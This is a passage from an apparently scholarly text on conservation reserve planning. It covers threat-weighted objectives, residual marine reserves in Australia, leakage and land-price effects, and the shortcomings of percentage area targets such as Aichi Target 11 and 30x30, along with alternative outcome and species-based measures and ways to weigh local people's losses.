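Here hᵢ is the share of the species' range in planning unit i, dᵢ is the fraction of that habitat that would be lost without protection, and eᵢ is the fraction of the loss that protection would prevent. As in the earlier formulas, xᵢ indicates whether the plan selects the unit, cᵢ is its cost and B is the budget. If protection is fully effective, site P scores 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0 and site Q scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a planner with a budget of 5 should protect Q. If rangers could stop only a quarter of the clearing, Q's score would fall to 0.1, and a less threatened site that they could defend might be a better choice.

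Maximizing representation is the same calculation without d and e. The two objectives therefore rank plans identically if every place faces the same threat and protection works equally well everywhere. When threats vary, a planner who maximizes representation may spend money on habitat that was never in danger. Differences in cost make this more likely, since unthreatened places are often the cheapest.

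To plan for many species at once, the planner can apply a benefit function to the share of each species' range that would remain at the end of the period, inside and outside reserves. Saving part of a range that is nearly gone can then count for more than saving the same amount of a widespread species' habitat.

Costs still matter under this objective. *Evaluating the Return in Ecosystem Services from Investment in Public Land Acquisitions* examined land that the state of Minnesota bought between 1989 and 2008. The cheapest purchases prevented less development than average, which fits the argument that low cost signals low threat. They were still usually the better investments, because the benefits per acre varied little across the study area. The benefits included cleaner water as well as wildlife habitat, so the finding may not apply to a plan concerned only with rare species. Still, it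 suggests comparing places by the loss avoided per dollar instead of simply choosing the most threatened ones.

### Adding harm to a plan for the oceans

In *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues (2026) tried including present harm to species in a plan for the world's oceans. They object that ordinary plans treat a species as if it faced the same pressure throughout its range. They divided the oceans into 145,894 planning units, each 50 km by 50 km, and mapped 773 threatened marine species: 361 vulnerable, 280 endangered and 132 critically endangered.

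The researchers considered four pressures that a marine reserve can reduce directly: targeted fishing, bycatch (the accidental capture of other animals), shipping, and habitat loss or damage. They left out climate change and pollution from land. For each species in each planning unit, they multiplied the local intensity of each pressure by the species' vulnerability to it, then added the four results:

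cumulative impact = Σⱼ (vulnerability to pressure j × intensity of pressure j)

The vulnerability scores came from traits such as mobility, reproduction and specialization. If a shark's vulnerability to bycatch were 0.8 and the intensity of bycatch in a planning unit were 0.5, bycatch would add 0.4 to the shark's impact score there. "Impact" here means harm to a species, not the difference that protection makes.

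Fleury and colleagues then used prioritizr to solve three minimum-set problems, with the value of commercial fishing as the cost. The Reference plan had to include 30% of every species' range. It contained 17.3% of the total harm, so they required the Impact plan to include at least that percentage of the harm to each species, with no target for ranges. The Hybrid plan had to meet both sets of targets.

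| Plan | Planning units selected | Share of all units | Cost (billion US dollars) | Cumulative impact reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43,826 | 30.0% | 10.9 | 17.3% |
| Impact | 17,660 | 12.1% | 6.52 | 19.6% |
| Hybrid | 44,115 | 30.2% | 11.7 | 21.0% |

The Reference plan covers 30% of the ocean but only 17.3% of the harm to threatened species. Planning units chosen at random would contain about 30% of that harm on average. The plan therefore disproportionately covers waters where these species are harmed less, as expected when the solver is set up to avoid valuable fishing grounds.

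The Impact plan reduces more harm than the Reference plan for 40% less money. It is cheaper because harm is concentrated, so it needs 60% fewer units. This is consistent with the idea that cost signals threat, because the more harmful places were also more expensive. Each unit in the Impact plan costs about $369,000 on average, compared with $249,000 in the Reference plan.

The two plans have different goals, however, because the Impact plan drops the requirement to include 30% of every range. Fleury and colleagues call it "probably unrealistic", since it targets areas that ocean industries depend on. Its cost is also incomplete, because it includes only the value of lost fishing, even though the plan's benefits include reduced harm from shipping.

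The Hybrid plan is the fairer comparison. It meets all the 30% targets, uses less than 1% more area than the Reference plan and costs 7% more, yet it reduces total harm by 21.0% instead of 17.3%, a relative improvement of 21%. About 91% of its planning units are also in the Reference plan, so the gain comes from changing a small part of the map. The plan still favours waters with below-average harm, since it covers 30% of the ocean but only 21% of the harm. A target higher than 17.3% might have corrected more of that bias, at a higher cost.

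The harm scores measure present pressure and do not predict which species will survive. The researchers assume that each plan removes all the harm in the units it selects, which would require strict rules and effective enforcement. They also add the four pressures together, although one may make another worse. They did not model where displaced fishing boats would go. They assume that displacement would reduce the benefits of all three plans, but the loss could be uneven, since a plan that closes busier waters would displace more boats.

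### Australia's marine reserves

Governments can create residual reserves without using an optimizer. In 2012, Australia added more than 2.3 million square kilometres of marine reserves in Commonwealth waters, which the national government controls. This brought its protected waters to about 3.1 million square kilometres, more than a third of its seas. In *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea*, Devillers, Pressey and colleagues (2015) compared the reserves with maps of fishing, oil exploration and seabed habitats.

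During the 11 years before the reserves took effect, the average catch per square kilometre was 5.6 to 13.9 times lower inside them than in waters that stayed open, depending on the region. Within the reserves, some zones banned all extraction, while others allowed activities that could include trawling and drilling. In every region but one, earlier catches had been 2.7 to 15 times higher in these looser zones than in the strict ones. The strict zones contained no petroleum permits or offshore wells.

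Most extraction takes place on the continental shelf, the shallow seabed near the coast. Strict zones covered 3.1% of the shelf but 20.0% of the deep abyssal plain. The government's scientists had also identified 45 areas of exceptional productivity or diversity. The median area was 60.7% inside reserves of some kind but less than 1% inside strict zones.

Devillers and colleagues attribute the pattern to planners trying to keep costs low without firm conservation targets. The planners aimed to represent every marine bioregion, a large area with its own mix of habitats and species, but apparently set no minimum area to protect in any of them. Protecting a small corner of a bioregion could therefore count as representing it, so planners could avoid places that industry wanted. Smallhorn-West and Pressey report that later revisions weakened the system further. The median share of a bioregion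 under strict protection fell from 3.7% in the 2012 plan to 1.8% in 2018, while the share of the catch that fishers gave up fell from 2.4% to 1.1%.

The planners of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, by contrast, did set minimums. In the 2004 rezoning, they applied the 20% targets mentioned earlier to each of 70 bioregions, and the zones closed to fishing grew from 4.6% to 33.3% of the park. Devillers and colleagues regard this as one of the world's best examples of representing marine life, partly because the bioregions were fairly small.

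Minimizing costs still affected which part of each bioregion the planners closed. After public consultation, they changed about 27% of the draft closed zones and cut the effect on trawling by a further 49%. The final plan closed only 4.8% of the area that boats had trawled in 2003, and 0.82% of the area they had trawled more than once that year. Some bioregions remained heavily exposed to trawling. Nobody had enough data on the seabed to know whether the closed parts held the same species as the trawled parts. If they did, the targets may have achieved their purpose with little loss to trawling. If not, the plan may have met every target while leaving the species most exposed to trawling unprotected.

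Devillers and colleagues examined where the reserves are and did not measure what happened to marine life afterwards. Low past catches strongly suggest that the strict zones changed fishing little at the time, but the zones could still be beneficial if trawlers or mining companies would later have moved into deeper water.

Devillers and colleagues propose four questions for planners to answer before minimizing opportunity costs:

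1. Do they intend the reserves to protect biodiversity?
2. Should more threatened species and habitats come first?
3. Should the reserves adequately represent every feature of interest?
4. Where the threatened part of a feature differs from the safer part, should the reserves adequately represent the threatened part too?

A planner who answers no should explain what will probably happen to the biodiversity left outside. If the answer to all four questions is yes and the objective enforces those answers, the planner can look for the cheapest plan with less risk that it will defeat its purpose. The Commonwealth reserves clearly met only the first condition. *Residual marine protected areas five years on* found that other scientists had widely taken up the researchers' work, but that it had influenced policy unevenly and had probably affected conservation practice less.

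### When the activity moves elsewhere

All the objectives so far assume that protecting one place leaves the others unchanged. In practice, loggers shut out of one forest may cut down another, a process called leakage. Renwick, Bode and Venter (2015), in *Reserves in Context*, modelled a region of N equal parcels, each with a chance q of losing its habitat over a period such as ten years. A planner protects R of them, and a fraction λ of the clearing that would have happened there moves to the remaining parcels. If the displaced clearing spreads evenly, each unprotected parcel's chance of loss becomes:

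q × (1 + λR / (N − R))

Suppose there are 100 parcels, each with a 20% chance of being cleared, and the planner protects ten. Without reserves, the expected loss is 20 parcels. With reserves and no leakage, it is 18. If half the prevented clearing moves elsewhere, the risk to each of the other 90 parcels rises from 20% to about 21.1%, and the expected loss is 19. The reserves then save one parcel on average instead of two, even though nothing inside them is cleared.

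Leakage can also turn a purchase into a net loss. In the model, protecting a single parcel helps only if it has more than λ times as many species as the average unprotected parcel. With λ at 0.5 and an average of 80 species, the parcel needs more than 40. Protecting a parcel with 30 species would save 0.2 × 30 = 6 local populations on average, but the displaced clearing would destroy 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8.

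Protecting a parcel can do harm if people would otherwise have cleared it and it has fewer species than the places they clear instead. Renwick and colleagues conclude that the old habit of protecting land nobody wanted can do such harm, but that goes too far for land that faces no threat. In their own model, when q is zero, a reserve saves nothing and displaces no clearing to other places.

Choosing the richest parcels first avoids this problem in the model, because even if all the clearing moves elsewhere, it moves to parcels with fewer species. Renwick and colleagues found the same using maps of 567 narrow-range mammals and 5,697 grid cells in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. The gain is larger where species are unevenly distributed, and disappears under complete leakage if every parcel has the same number of species. Real loggers probably move to similar forest nearby, so they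 may harm many of the species the reserve was meant to help.

Estimates of leakage vary widely. Renwick and colleagues cite a study suggesting that when one country reduces logging, increases in other countries may offset 42% to 95% of the reduction. Another study found that timber extraction abroad offset almost 40% of the forest regrowth that followed logging restrictions in Vietnam. Leakage could exceed 100% if farmers moved to poorer soil and needed more land to grow the same amount. If half the clearing prevented in site Q moved to site P, protecting Q would save 20% of the range instead of 40%.

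### When reserves change land prices

The usual objective also treats costs as fixed, although a large purchase can raise the price of the remaining land. Resources for the Future's *To Avoid Harm, Land Trusts Must Consider Market Forces* (2006) summarizes an economic analysis of this effect by Paul Armsworth and colleagues. When land trusts, which are charities, buy land to conserve it, they leave less for builders. This can raise prices and move development to places that also need protection. A reserve can also attract development because people like living beside open space.

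Suppose a land trust has 12 to spend and parcels cost 2 each. If it assumes fixed prices, it will plan to buy six. But if each purchase raises the price of the remaining parcels by 0.5, the trust pays 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for the first four and cannot afford a fifth. If those first parcels had little value for wildlife, the trust has also made the better ones more expensive and more attractive to developers. Resources for the Future therefore recommends good species surveys as well as attention to prices.

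Evidence from Door County, Wisconsin, suggests that protecting land can displace a substantial amount of development onto land nearby. *Does the Conservation of Land Reduce Development?* (2016) fitted a statistical model to records of protected land and the subdivision of private parcels from 1978 to 2009, to estimate how protected land affected neighbouring owners' decisions to subdivide. The researchers then removed one protected area at a time from a simulation and compared the amount of development within half a mile with and without it.

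New protected land made nearby owners more likely to subdivide. About 79% of the protected areas reduced development overall, but 57% changed the total by less than 10% in either direction, so these mostly changed where in the neighbourhood houses were built. Protected land may attract more building in Door County, a scenic peninsula with about two million tourist visits a year, than in an ordinary farming district.

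Land-use restrictions can move activity even when no land is bought for conservation. *The Cost of Species Protection*, a study of the US Endangered Species Act, compared parcels with identical histories of protection. It found that the act shifted land sales from inside protected areas to outside them and slightly raised the value of homes and vacant land. A 2025 summary with the same title from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that sales were slightly lower just inside the boundaries than just outside, especially for new homes.

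EPIC also reports that the strictest habitat designations had no effect on nearby home sales, and suggests this may be because officials consider local housing trends when they draw the boundaries. If officials avoid places where people want to build, the protection may be partly residual. But the law doesn't let officials consider economic factors for looser designations, and those had no effect on sales either, so how officials draw the boundaries may not explain the result.

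Planners can build price changes into the optimization, as *Dynamic Reserve Selection* (Tóth, Haight and Rogers, 2011) does for areas facing urban growth. They then need to estimate how much each purchase changes prices, which is difficult because public agencies and land trusts often buy scenic land that would have attracted other buyers anyway.

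## Setting an area target that governments are judged by

Many governments that commission conservation plans have promised to meet an area target, a policy goal to protect a certain percentage of land or sea. They decide how to meet it, and like a solver that minimizes cost, they can look for the cheapest land that counts. The best-documented example is Aichi Target 11, one of 20 targets for 2020 that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, adopted in 2010. The target was to conserve 17% of land and inland waters and 10% of coastal and marine areas.

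Target 11 also required protected areas to include places of particular importance for biodiversity, represent the full range of ecosystems, be connected to one another, and be managed effectively and equitably. A country that protected 17% of its land as a single desert reserve without any rangers would have met the area requirement but not the target as a whole. However, only the area requirement had a percentage attached, and the target did not specify how much connection was enough or how to judge whether management was equitable.

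### How the number displaced the clauses

Many countries used the percentages as their only measure of progress, according to Visconti, Butchart and colleagues (2019) in *Protected area targets post-2020*. The press did much the same. For example, Good Morning America's *World meets 10-year target to increase area of protected land on Earth* (2021) reported success based on land area alone. Protected Planet, the official database of protected areas, later concluded that because of an "outsized focus on percentage coverage", none of the other components it discussed had been fully implemented.

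The gap was visible well before the deadline. *Preventing perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (Barnes, Glew and colleagues, 2018) reported that at least 40% of countries had already designated 17% of their land as protected. Yet more than a quarter of the world's land ecoregions (large areas with their own characteristic species) and half of its marine ecoregions had less than 5% of their area protected. Only 30% of marine protected areas had enough capacity to be managed effectively, and hardly anyone assessed whether reserves were connected with one another.

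Barnes and colleagues explain this using Goodhart's law. Their argument has five steps:

1. Countries earn credit for what the indicators measure. The indicators for extent and for representation both rise when a country protects more area.
2. Opportunity costs vary widely from place to place, so a country can gain the most area for the least sacrifice by creating large reserves where few people want to use the land or sea.
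3. Governments therefore work to raise the percentage, and this effort becomes separate from the original purpose of conserving biodiversity.
4. Once institutions adopt the indicator, officials come to see adding area as the correct policy and overlook alternatives that might work as well or better.
5. Reserves are close to permanent, so the world may be left with a network designed for area instead of impact.

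They expect an area target to lead governments to put conservation effort where it achieves little, and to count "paper parks", which have legal status but no real protection, as progress. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds, without checking whether it has trained staff or whether the patients live.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is a claim that the measure got worse, because Goodhart's law describes a measure that worked reasonably well until people were judged by it. If governments had always put reserves on leftover land, the number of protected hectares was a poor guide to conservation long before 2010, and the negotiators adopted a measure that was already bad. A better measure would solve that problem. But if pressure from governments degrades any measure, the replacement will need protection against the same pressure.

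### Poor siting before and after the target

Reserves were already badly placed before Target 11, so the target cannot have caused that pattern. The best evidence is *High and Far*, which Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff published in 2009, a year before the Aichi targets. They tested the protected areas of 147 countries for bias in elevation, slope, distance from roads and cities, and suitability for farming. In most countries, reserves were on higher and steeper land, and farther from roads and cities, than they would have been without bias. Within countries, the more strictly protected reserves were more biased.

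In 2014, Oscar Venter and colleagues compared maps of protected areas with the ranges of 4,118 threatened birds, mammals and amphibians to see what this pattern meant for species. They found that 17% of the species occurred in no protected area and 85% had less coverage than they probably needed to persist. Barnes and colleagues describe the 85% as "unrepresented" in protected areas, which overstates the finding, since most of those species had some protection.

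Venter's team then used planning software to compare ways of expanding the network to 17% of land. Choosing the cheapest land increased the number of adequately covered species by only 6%, even when the plan represented every ecoregion. A plan that considered threatened species as well as cost could adequately cover five times as many for 1.5 times the money. A country could therefore reach the 17% target and satisfy a literal reading of the representation clause while doing very little for threatened animals. The plans were simulated and scored on how much of each species' range they included, so the results do not show how many species would survive.

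In practice, governments seem to have come closer to the cheap plan. A later study by Venter and colleagues found that reserves created between 2004 and 2014, like older ones, mostly avoided good farmland and did not favour places with many threatened species. Visconti and colleagues cite an estimate that the same area of new reserves could have adequately represented 30 times as many threatened species. That figure is an upper limit, because no government has the data or the freedom of an optimizer choosing land anywhere on Earth, but even a small fraction of that improvement would have been large.

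None of this shows that the target made siting worse. Suppose a government has 20 to spend on land. Each percentage point of the country's area costs 1 in the desert, where nothing threatens wildlife, and 10 in the lowlands, where farmers will clear half of any unprotected habitat. To meet an area target that requires 7 more percentage points, the government buys all of them in the desert for a total of 7 and spends the other 13 on roads.

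The effect of the target depends on what the government would have done without it. If it would have bought the same desert anyway, the target changed nothing. If it would have bought no land, the target produced a reserve that may become useful one day. But if it would have spent all 20 on two percentage points of lowland, the target diverted the money, and farmers will clear habitat equal to one percentage point of the country. The target caused poor siting only in this last case. In the other two, it failed to correct the government's existing preference for cheap land.

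There is clear evidence that Target 11 failed to correct poor siting, but weaker evidence that it made siting worse. Barnes and colleagues cite a study which found that ecoregions had become slightly better represented over a decade, but no more than if governments had placed reserves at random. This looks more like indifference to representation than a new tendency to avoid neglected ecosystems. *Extent, characteristics and policy applications of Key Biodiversity Areas* reports that sites of recognized global importance make up a shrinking proportion of all protected areas. The target could have caused this decline, but so could governments protecting the easiest of those sites first.

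It is difficult to isolate the effect of having a target by comparing reserves created before and after Target 11, because the Convention already had a target of effectively conserving at least 10% of each ecological region by 2010. Such comparisons are partly between two percentage targets.

The same problem affects the dispute over whether Target 11 led governments to protect more land at all. Visconti and colleagues argue that there is no evidence it did, since governments added protected area half as fast between 2010 and 2014 as in the previous five years. But the earlier period ended with the deadline for the previous target, when governments had most reason to hurry, and large reserves take years to negotiate. By March 2018, the protected share had risen since 2010 by 2.3 percentage points on land, to 15%, and by 5.4 points in the ocean, to 7%. Good Morning America reported that more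 than 42% of the coverage in 2021 had been added in the preceding decade. Neither the growth nor the slowdown shows what effect the target had without an estimate of what governments would have protected otherwise.

Visconti and colleagues identify three further weaknesses, which do not depend on this dispute. A target for total area lets a government remove protection from a valuable place and make up the total somewhere less important. Different parts of an ecoregion can have different species, so representing every ecoregion doesn't guarantee representing every species. And countries' promises may not add up to the global goal. One study compared 79 national commitments with the additional protection needed to meet some of Target 11's components, and 35 fell short.

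### 30x30 and the counts in 2026

In December 2022, the Convention's 196 parties replaced the Aichi targets with 23 new ones. Target 3, known as 30x30, is to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030. According to the *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the target also requires protected areas to be effective, well connected, equitable and located in the places most important for biodiversity and for the benefits people get from nature. These clauses are similar to those of Target 11, and the measure first chosen was similar too. Down To Earth reports that the headline indicator, the main figure countries report, originally focused on percentage coverage.

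There is still little information about the other clauses. Protected Planet reported in 2024 that countries had submitted governance assessments for only 0.22% of the protected and conserved area on land and 0.001% at sea. In October of that year the IUCN (2024), the conservation union that helps run the database, concluded that there was too little data to judge whether these areas were working for people and nature.

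The parties held their first full review of the new targets in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reported that the world was off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030. This summary covers the targets as a group and does not show how far behind each one is. Carbon Brief's *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* described an earlier draft, which noted progress in expanding and managing protected areas, especially at sea.

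How close the world is to 30% depends on who is counting and what they include. Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas* gives one total for protected areas and a larger one that adds "other effective area-based conservation measures", which are places, such as a well-managed water catchment, that bring lasting benefits to wildlife even if conservation is not their main aim. GlobeNewswire's *Latest Global Report Reveals Major Successes and Gaps in Species Protection* (2025) used a narrower count of formal protection, while Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* (2026), a dashboard from an advocacy group, shows a higher figure. The largest figure comes from a study in *Nature* led by Helen O'Neill, which FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026) and Al Bayan's *دراسة تكشف مفاجأة* (2026) describe.

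| Source of count | Date | Land | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Protected Planet Report 2024 Executive Summary*, protected and other conserved areas | 2024 | 17.6% | |
| GlobeNewswire, formal protection | October 2025 | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Protected Planet, protected areas only | August 2026 | 17.36% | 9.81% |
| Protected Planet, with other conserved areas | August 2026 | 18.45% | 10.03% |
| Campaign for Nature | 2026 | 19.6% | |
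| O'Neill and colleagues, as reported by Al Bayan | October 2026 | 26.8% | |

The rows use different definitions, so they do not form a trend. The drop from 17.6% to 15.1%, for example, does not mean that countries abolished reserves. Definitions can change national figures just as much. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia’s protected areas* found that protected areas covered 9.4% of the country in September 2024. The global database also lists forest priority areas, which are not protected areas, and including them raises the figure to 12.4%.

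Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within* (2026), published in September, estimates that existing government commitments would bring protection to about 27% of land and 12% of the ocean by 2030. O'Neill's similar figure is a wider count of what already exists, so the resemblance to the 27% is a coincidence.

### Whether recounting is progress

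O'Neill and colleagues combined the global database with national records from 25 countries and territories. The national records contained many areas missing from the official total, often managed by Indigenous communities, private landowners or local organizations. Including them raised the estimate from 18.5% to 26.8% of the world's land, which would close 72% of the 11.5-point gap between the official figure and 30% without any new reserves.

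Whether that counts as progress depends on how one reads the promise. If governments promised that 30% of land would be in some form of conservation, then a forest that a community has looked after for generations should count, and earlier totals were wrong to leave it out. But negotiators agreed to 30% when the official figure was about 17%, which implied roughly 13 percentage points of new protection. If the promise was to protect that much more, a government that fills the gap with land already under conservation reaches 30% without adding the protection it promised.

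Recounting does not by itself change what happens to wildlife. It could do so later, for example if official recognition helps a community resist a mine or get money for rangers. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare recognized areas with similar unrecognized ones. The count can also fail to fall when conservation stops. University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* describes projects that have lost their funding or stopped operating but still appear in progress reports.

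For planners, the recount's most useful result is that 51 of the 173 ecological regions O'Neill's team examined (29%) had less than 10% of their land under protection, even after the researchers added the overlooked areas. Governments cannot explain this shortfall by pointing to the additional areas in these national records. Al Bayan reports that grasslands and shrublands remain poorly protected. A rise in the global total could easily hide these gaps.

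### What a single number does well

Barnes and colleagues want to abandon area targets but concede much of the case for them. The percentages are simple, objective, comparable between countries and cheap to measure, unlike the clauses about quality. Numbers also help people with different priorities work towards the same goal. A finance minister can understand a 30% target without training in ecology, and a campaigner can check whether it has been met.

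Protected-area coverage has also grown while much else in conservation policy has stalled. *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years* (Watson, 2026) reviewed progress on the 13 priority requirements and 14 priority international actions that UN and conservation bodies set out in 1980. Most of the key priorities were at best partly achieved. Protected areas were the only clear exception. They now cover far more than the strategy envisaged, although Watson notes that many imperfections limit their effectiveness. This assessment carries some weight because Watson, as one of Visconti's co-authors, has also criticised percentage targets.

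It is still open to two interpretations. A clear number may have got governments to act where vaguer goals did not, or governments may have done the easiest thing on the list, which was also the easiest to count, and neglected the rest. The recent record fits both. In August 2026 the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) described promising efforts on the conservation targets but sluggish progress on raising money, redirecting harmful subsidies and including more people in decisions. Those measures would reduce pressure on land outside reserves, but they would leave people who currently benefit worse off.

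There is also a biological argument for protecting a large area. Animals that roam widely or live at low density need a lot of habitat, and a network of small, excellent sites may contain too little of it. Some remote land will also face threats in future. These are good reasons to want large reserves, but they support a percentage target only if governments protect land where those species live and where a threat is plausible. The target doesn't ensure this, because protecting an ice cap raises the global percentage as much as protecting a forest of the same size.

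Australia's marine reserves offer a more practical defence. The requirement to represent every bioregion had far more force on the Great Barrier Reef, where it came with a 20% minimum, than in the Commonwealth reserves, where it apparently had no minimum. Target 11's problem may therefore be that it set numbers only for total area, and numerical minimums could strengthen its other clauses.

### Targets for outcomes

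Visconti and colleagues propose a different kind of target, under which countries would document the biodiversity value of every site of global significance and then retain or restore it. A site's value means the species, ecosystems or ecological processes that qualified it as important, so each site has its own list of what to monitor. The measures of progress would be the average distance of these features from a reference level and the proportion that are at or above it.

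One example is a group of wetlands in western Almería, Spain. The site qualified because of its white-headed ducks, which numbered about 2,000 in 1995, and its Audouin's gulls, which had 61 breeding pairs in 1996. Later counts found 1,700 ducks and 52 pairs of gulls. Both are about 15% below their reference levels, so the average distance from the reference is about −15%, and the proportion of species at or above it is 0 out of 2. A government could not improve these results by protecting land that these birds do not use.

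Both figures are necessary. If the ducks disappeared and the gulls doubled, the average distance would be zero unless the calculation ignored gains above the reference level, but the proportion would still show that one of the two birds had fallen short.

Visconti and colleagues chose to measure outcomes instead of impact. They argue that estimating a counterfactual for every site could delay adoption of the target without helping wildlife much. Barnes and colleagues want to move further towards measuring impact, starting with estimates of avoided deforestation for all forest reserves. Measuring outcomes has the weakness described earlier, that a site nobody threatens looks like a success. This weakness matters less for a target that covers every important site, because a government cannot score well by choosing only the safe ones.

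A government could, however, influence which sites are on the list. More than 16,000 Key Biodiversity Areas had been documented by 2019, but surveys were far from complete. A ministry that expects blame for declines has little reason to pay for surveys that would add vulnerable sites. Visconti and colleagues partly anticipate this with a third figure, the percentage of animal and plant classes and ecosystem types for which the search for important sites is complete. Even so, their expectation that perverse outcomes are unlikely seems too confident. Reference levels from the 1990s may already reflect earlier losses, and a migratory bird may decline because of hunting in another country.

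### An index of species instead of hectares

The Species Protection Index also measures coverage, but it accounts for which species' habitat the protected area contains. For each species, it compares the amount of protected habitat with a target, which is a larger share of the range for species with small ranges. A species scores 100 once its target is met, and further protection doesn't raise the score. The index is the average of these scores across species.

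A hypothetical country with two frog species illustrates the difference. One species has a target of 300 square kilometres, of which 150 are protected, so it scores 50. The other has a target of 20, all of them protected, so it scores 100. The country's index is the average, 75. A new reserve in a desert where neither frog lives would raise the country's protected percentage but leave the index at 75. Protecting another 60 square kilometres of the first frog's habitat would raise its score to 70 and the index to 85.

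Map of Life's *Species protection rises 6% on land and 4% in the seas* (2025) reports that the global index rose in a year from 47.8 to 50.9 for land vertebrates and from 59.8 to 62.1 for marine fish and mammals. The gains followed an increase in protected area of 0.7% of land and 1.4% of the sea, but some of that area was newly recognized or reported rather than newly protected. GlobeNewswire attributes national improvements to both new reserves and better reporting. The index gives governments a better reason to choose useful places than an area target does, but they can still raise their scores by reporting areas that were already protected.

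It also shares the limits of surrogates and representation targets. The World Bank points out that protection has historically favoured places with well-documented mammals and birds, while plants and invertebrates remain underrepresented. Map of Life's partners helped by adding trees in 2025, with a score of 58.3. But the frog's 60 square kilometres count the same whether they lie on a cliff or in the path of a new plantation, and whether or not anyone enforces the rules.

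### Minimum standards and plans for the whole country

Another fix keeps the area target but restricts which hectares count towards it. Barnes and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring at least half of protected areas to exceed a minimum standard of management, and adding a clause against residual reserves. This would set numbers for qualities that Target 11 only described, and would distinguish staffed parks from those that exist only on a map.

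Visconti and colleagues cite a study in which management scores were only marginally correlated with trends in animal populations. They find this unsurprising, since the scores record things like staff, equipment and law enforcement instead of results for wildlife. A government could raise its scores by buying trucks, even if wildlife didn't benefit. A legal standard, such as a ban on trawling, is easier to verify, but governments can meet it where nobody trawls. Similarly, the European reserves described earlier had strict rules mainly where there was little pressure to develop. A standard would therefore work better if it applied separately within each ecosystem, to both the threatened and the safe parts.

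Target 1 of the 2022 agreement is broader, asking countries to plan and manage all their land and sea to bring the loss of places with high biodiversity importance close to zero by 2030. Planning the whole country at once would let officials see when a cheap reserve leaves a threatened ecosystem unprotected, or when protecting one forest will push clearing into another. They could also use tools other than reserves, such as limits on where roads and farms can expand.

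The headline indicator for Target 1 is the percentage of land and sea covered by spatial plans that take biodiversity into account. A country can reach 100% with a plan that permits clearing almost everywhere. The loss of important habitat would be a better measure, and satellites already track some of it, at least in forests.

Barnes and colleagues also suggest piloting the wording of a new target and looking for perverse outcomes before adopting it. Planners could do much of this by entering the draft target and realistic land costs into a program such as prioritizr, finding the cheapest plan that complies, and showing the map to the negotiators. If the plan consists mostly of ice, desert and deep water, the negotiators could change the wording before 196 governments start looking for the cheapest way to comply.

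## Bringing people's values into the plan

People fish, farm, hunt or worship in almost every place worth protecting. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, point out that the benefits of conservation are spread across a nation or the whole world, while the lost income falls mostly on people living nearby. Planners have treated those people's values as a cost to minimize, as a limit the plan must respect, as further objectives with their own weights, or as matters to negotiate, with software only supplying options. The choice affects who loses from a plan and how easily anyone can see those losses.

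### One figure for everyone's losses

The simplest method is to add up what everyone would give up, the opportunity cost described earlier, and look for the plan with the lowest total. *Multiple-use spatial planning for sustainable development and conservation* (Neubert, McGowan and colleagues, 2025) calls this total a composite cost. The method needs little data and is easy to explain, but it can hide who bears the losses.

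Suppose five villages fish the same bay and each earns 50 a year from it. Two plans meet every conservation target. One closes a single large area, which is village A's main fishing ground. The other closes several small areas scattered around the bay.

| Plan | Loss to village A | Loss to each of the other four | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single closure | 36 | 1 | 40 |
| Scattered closures | 9 | 9 | 45 |

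A solver that minimizes the total cost selects the single closure. The planners can truthfully report that it costs the bay's fishers 16% of their income, compared with 18% for the alternative, even though Village A loses 72%. The planners had Village A's figure when they estimated the costs, but the total does not show it.

A composite cost can also consistently favour richer users. Industrial boats often earn more from a patch of sea than canoes do, so a plan that avoids closing valuable waters will tend to close the canoe fishers' grounds instead. Neubert and colleagues warn that a single cost map for all fisheries can hide this bias.

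Adding costs in different units causes another problem. To combine hours of fishing, dollars spent on patrols and kilometres from a port, planners may rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1. If one site has 1,000 hours of fishing a year and all the others have between 10 and 50, the others score only 0.01 to 0.05, and fishing there hardly affects the plan. Neubert and colleagues recommend making a separate plan for each kind of cost, or setting limits.

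### Limits and weights

A limit protects a group directly. If the planners of the invented bay add a rule that no village may lose more than 20% of its income, the rule excludes the single closure and the solver selects the scattered closures. Solving the problem with and without the rule shows that it costs 5 a year across the whole bay.

It is hard to decide where to set the limit. Suppose a new survey makes a third plan possible, which costs village A 11 and the others 1 each. The total is 15, but village A would lose 22% of its income, so the solver rejects the plan and keeps one that costs three times as much. Village A might have accepted the third plan in return for a small payment. A limit also requires separate data for each group, so nobody can set one for a group that is missing from the data.

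Planners can add flexibility by dividing a region into several kinds of zone, such as one that bans trawling but allows line fishing. Each zone has its own targets and costs. But the usual software still adds up the costs of all the zones, so a loss to one group can again go unnoticed in the total.

Another approach is to make people's interests objectives in their own right, alongside conservation. Planners usually give each objective a weight and maximize the weighted sum:

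maximise w × (conservation score) + (1 − w) × (fishing score)

Here w is the weight given to conservation relative to fishing, between 0 and 1. Writing it down lets people dispute it. A less visible flaw in the formula is that weighted sums favour extreme solutions and can miss good compromises, as Dujardin and Chadès (2016) explain in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*.

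For example, suppose there are three plans. The first scores 90 for conservation and 10 for fishing, the second scores 10 and 90, and the third scores 45 on both. With equal weights, the first two plans each score 50 and the third scores 45. Any other weights raise the score of one of the first two plans, while the third stays at 45. So the third plan never scores highest, although it may be the only one both sides could accept, and neither of the others beats it on both counts.

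Dujardin and Chadès recommend asking decision-makers what level of each objective they would like, instead of asking for weights. The computer then looks for the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest:

maximise the smallest value of λⱼ(fⱼ − aⱼ) over all objectives j

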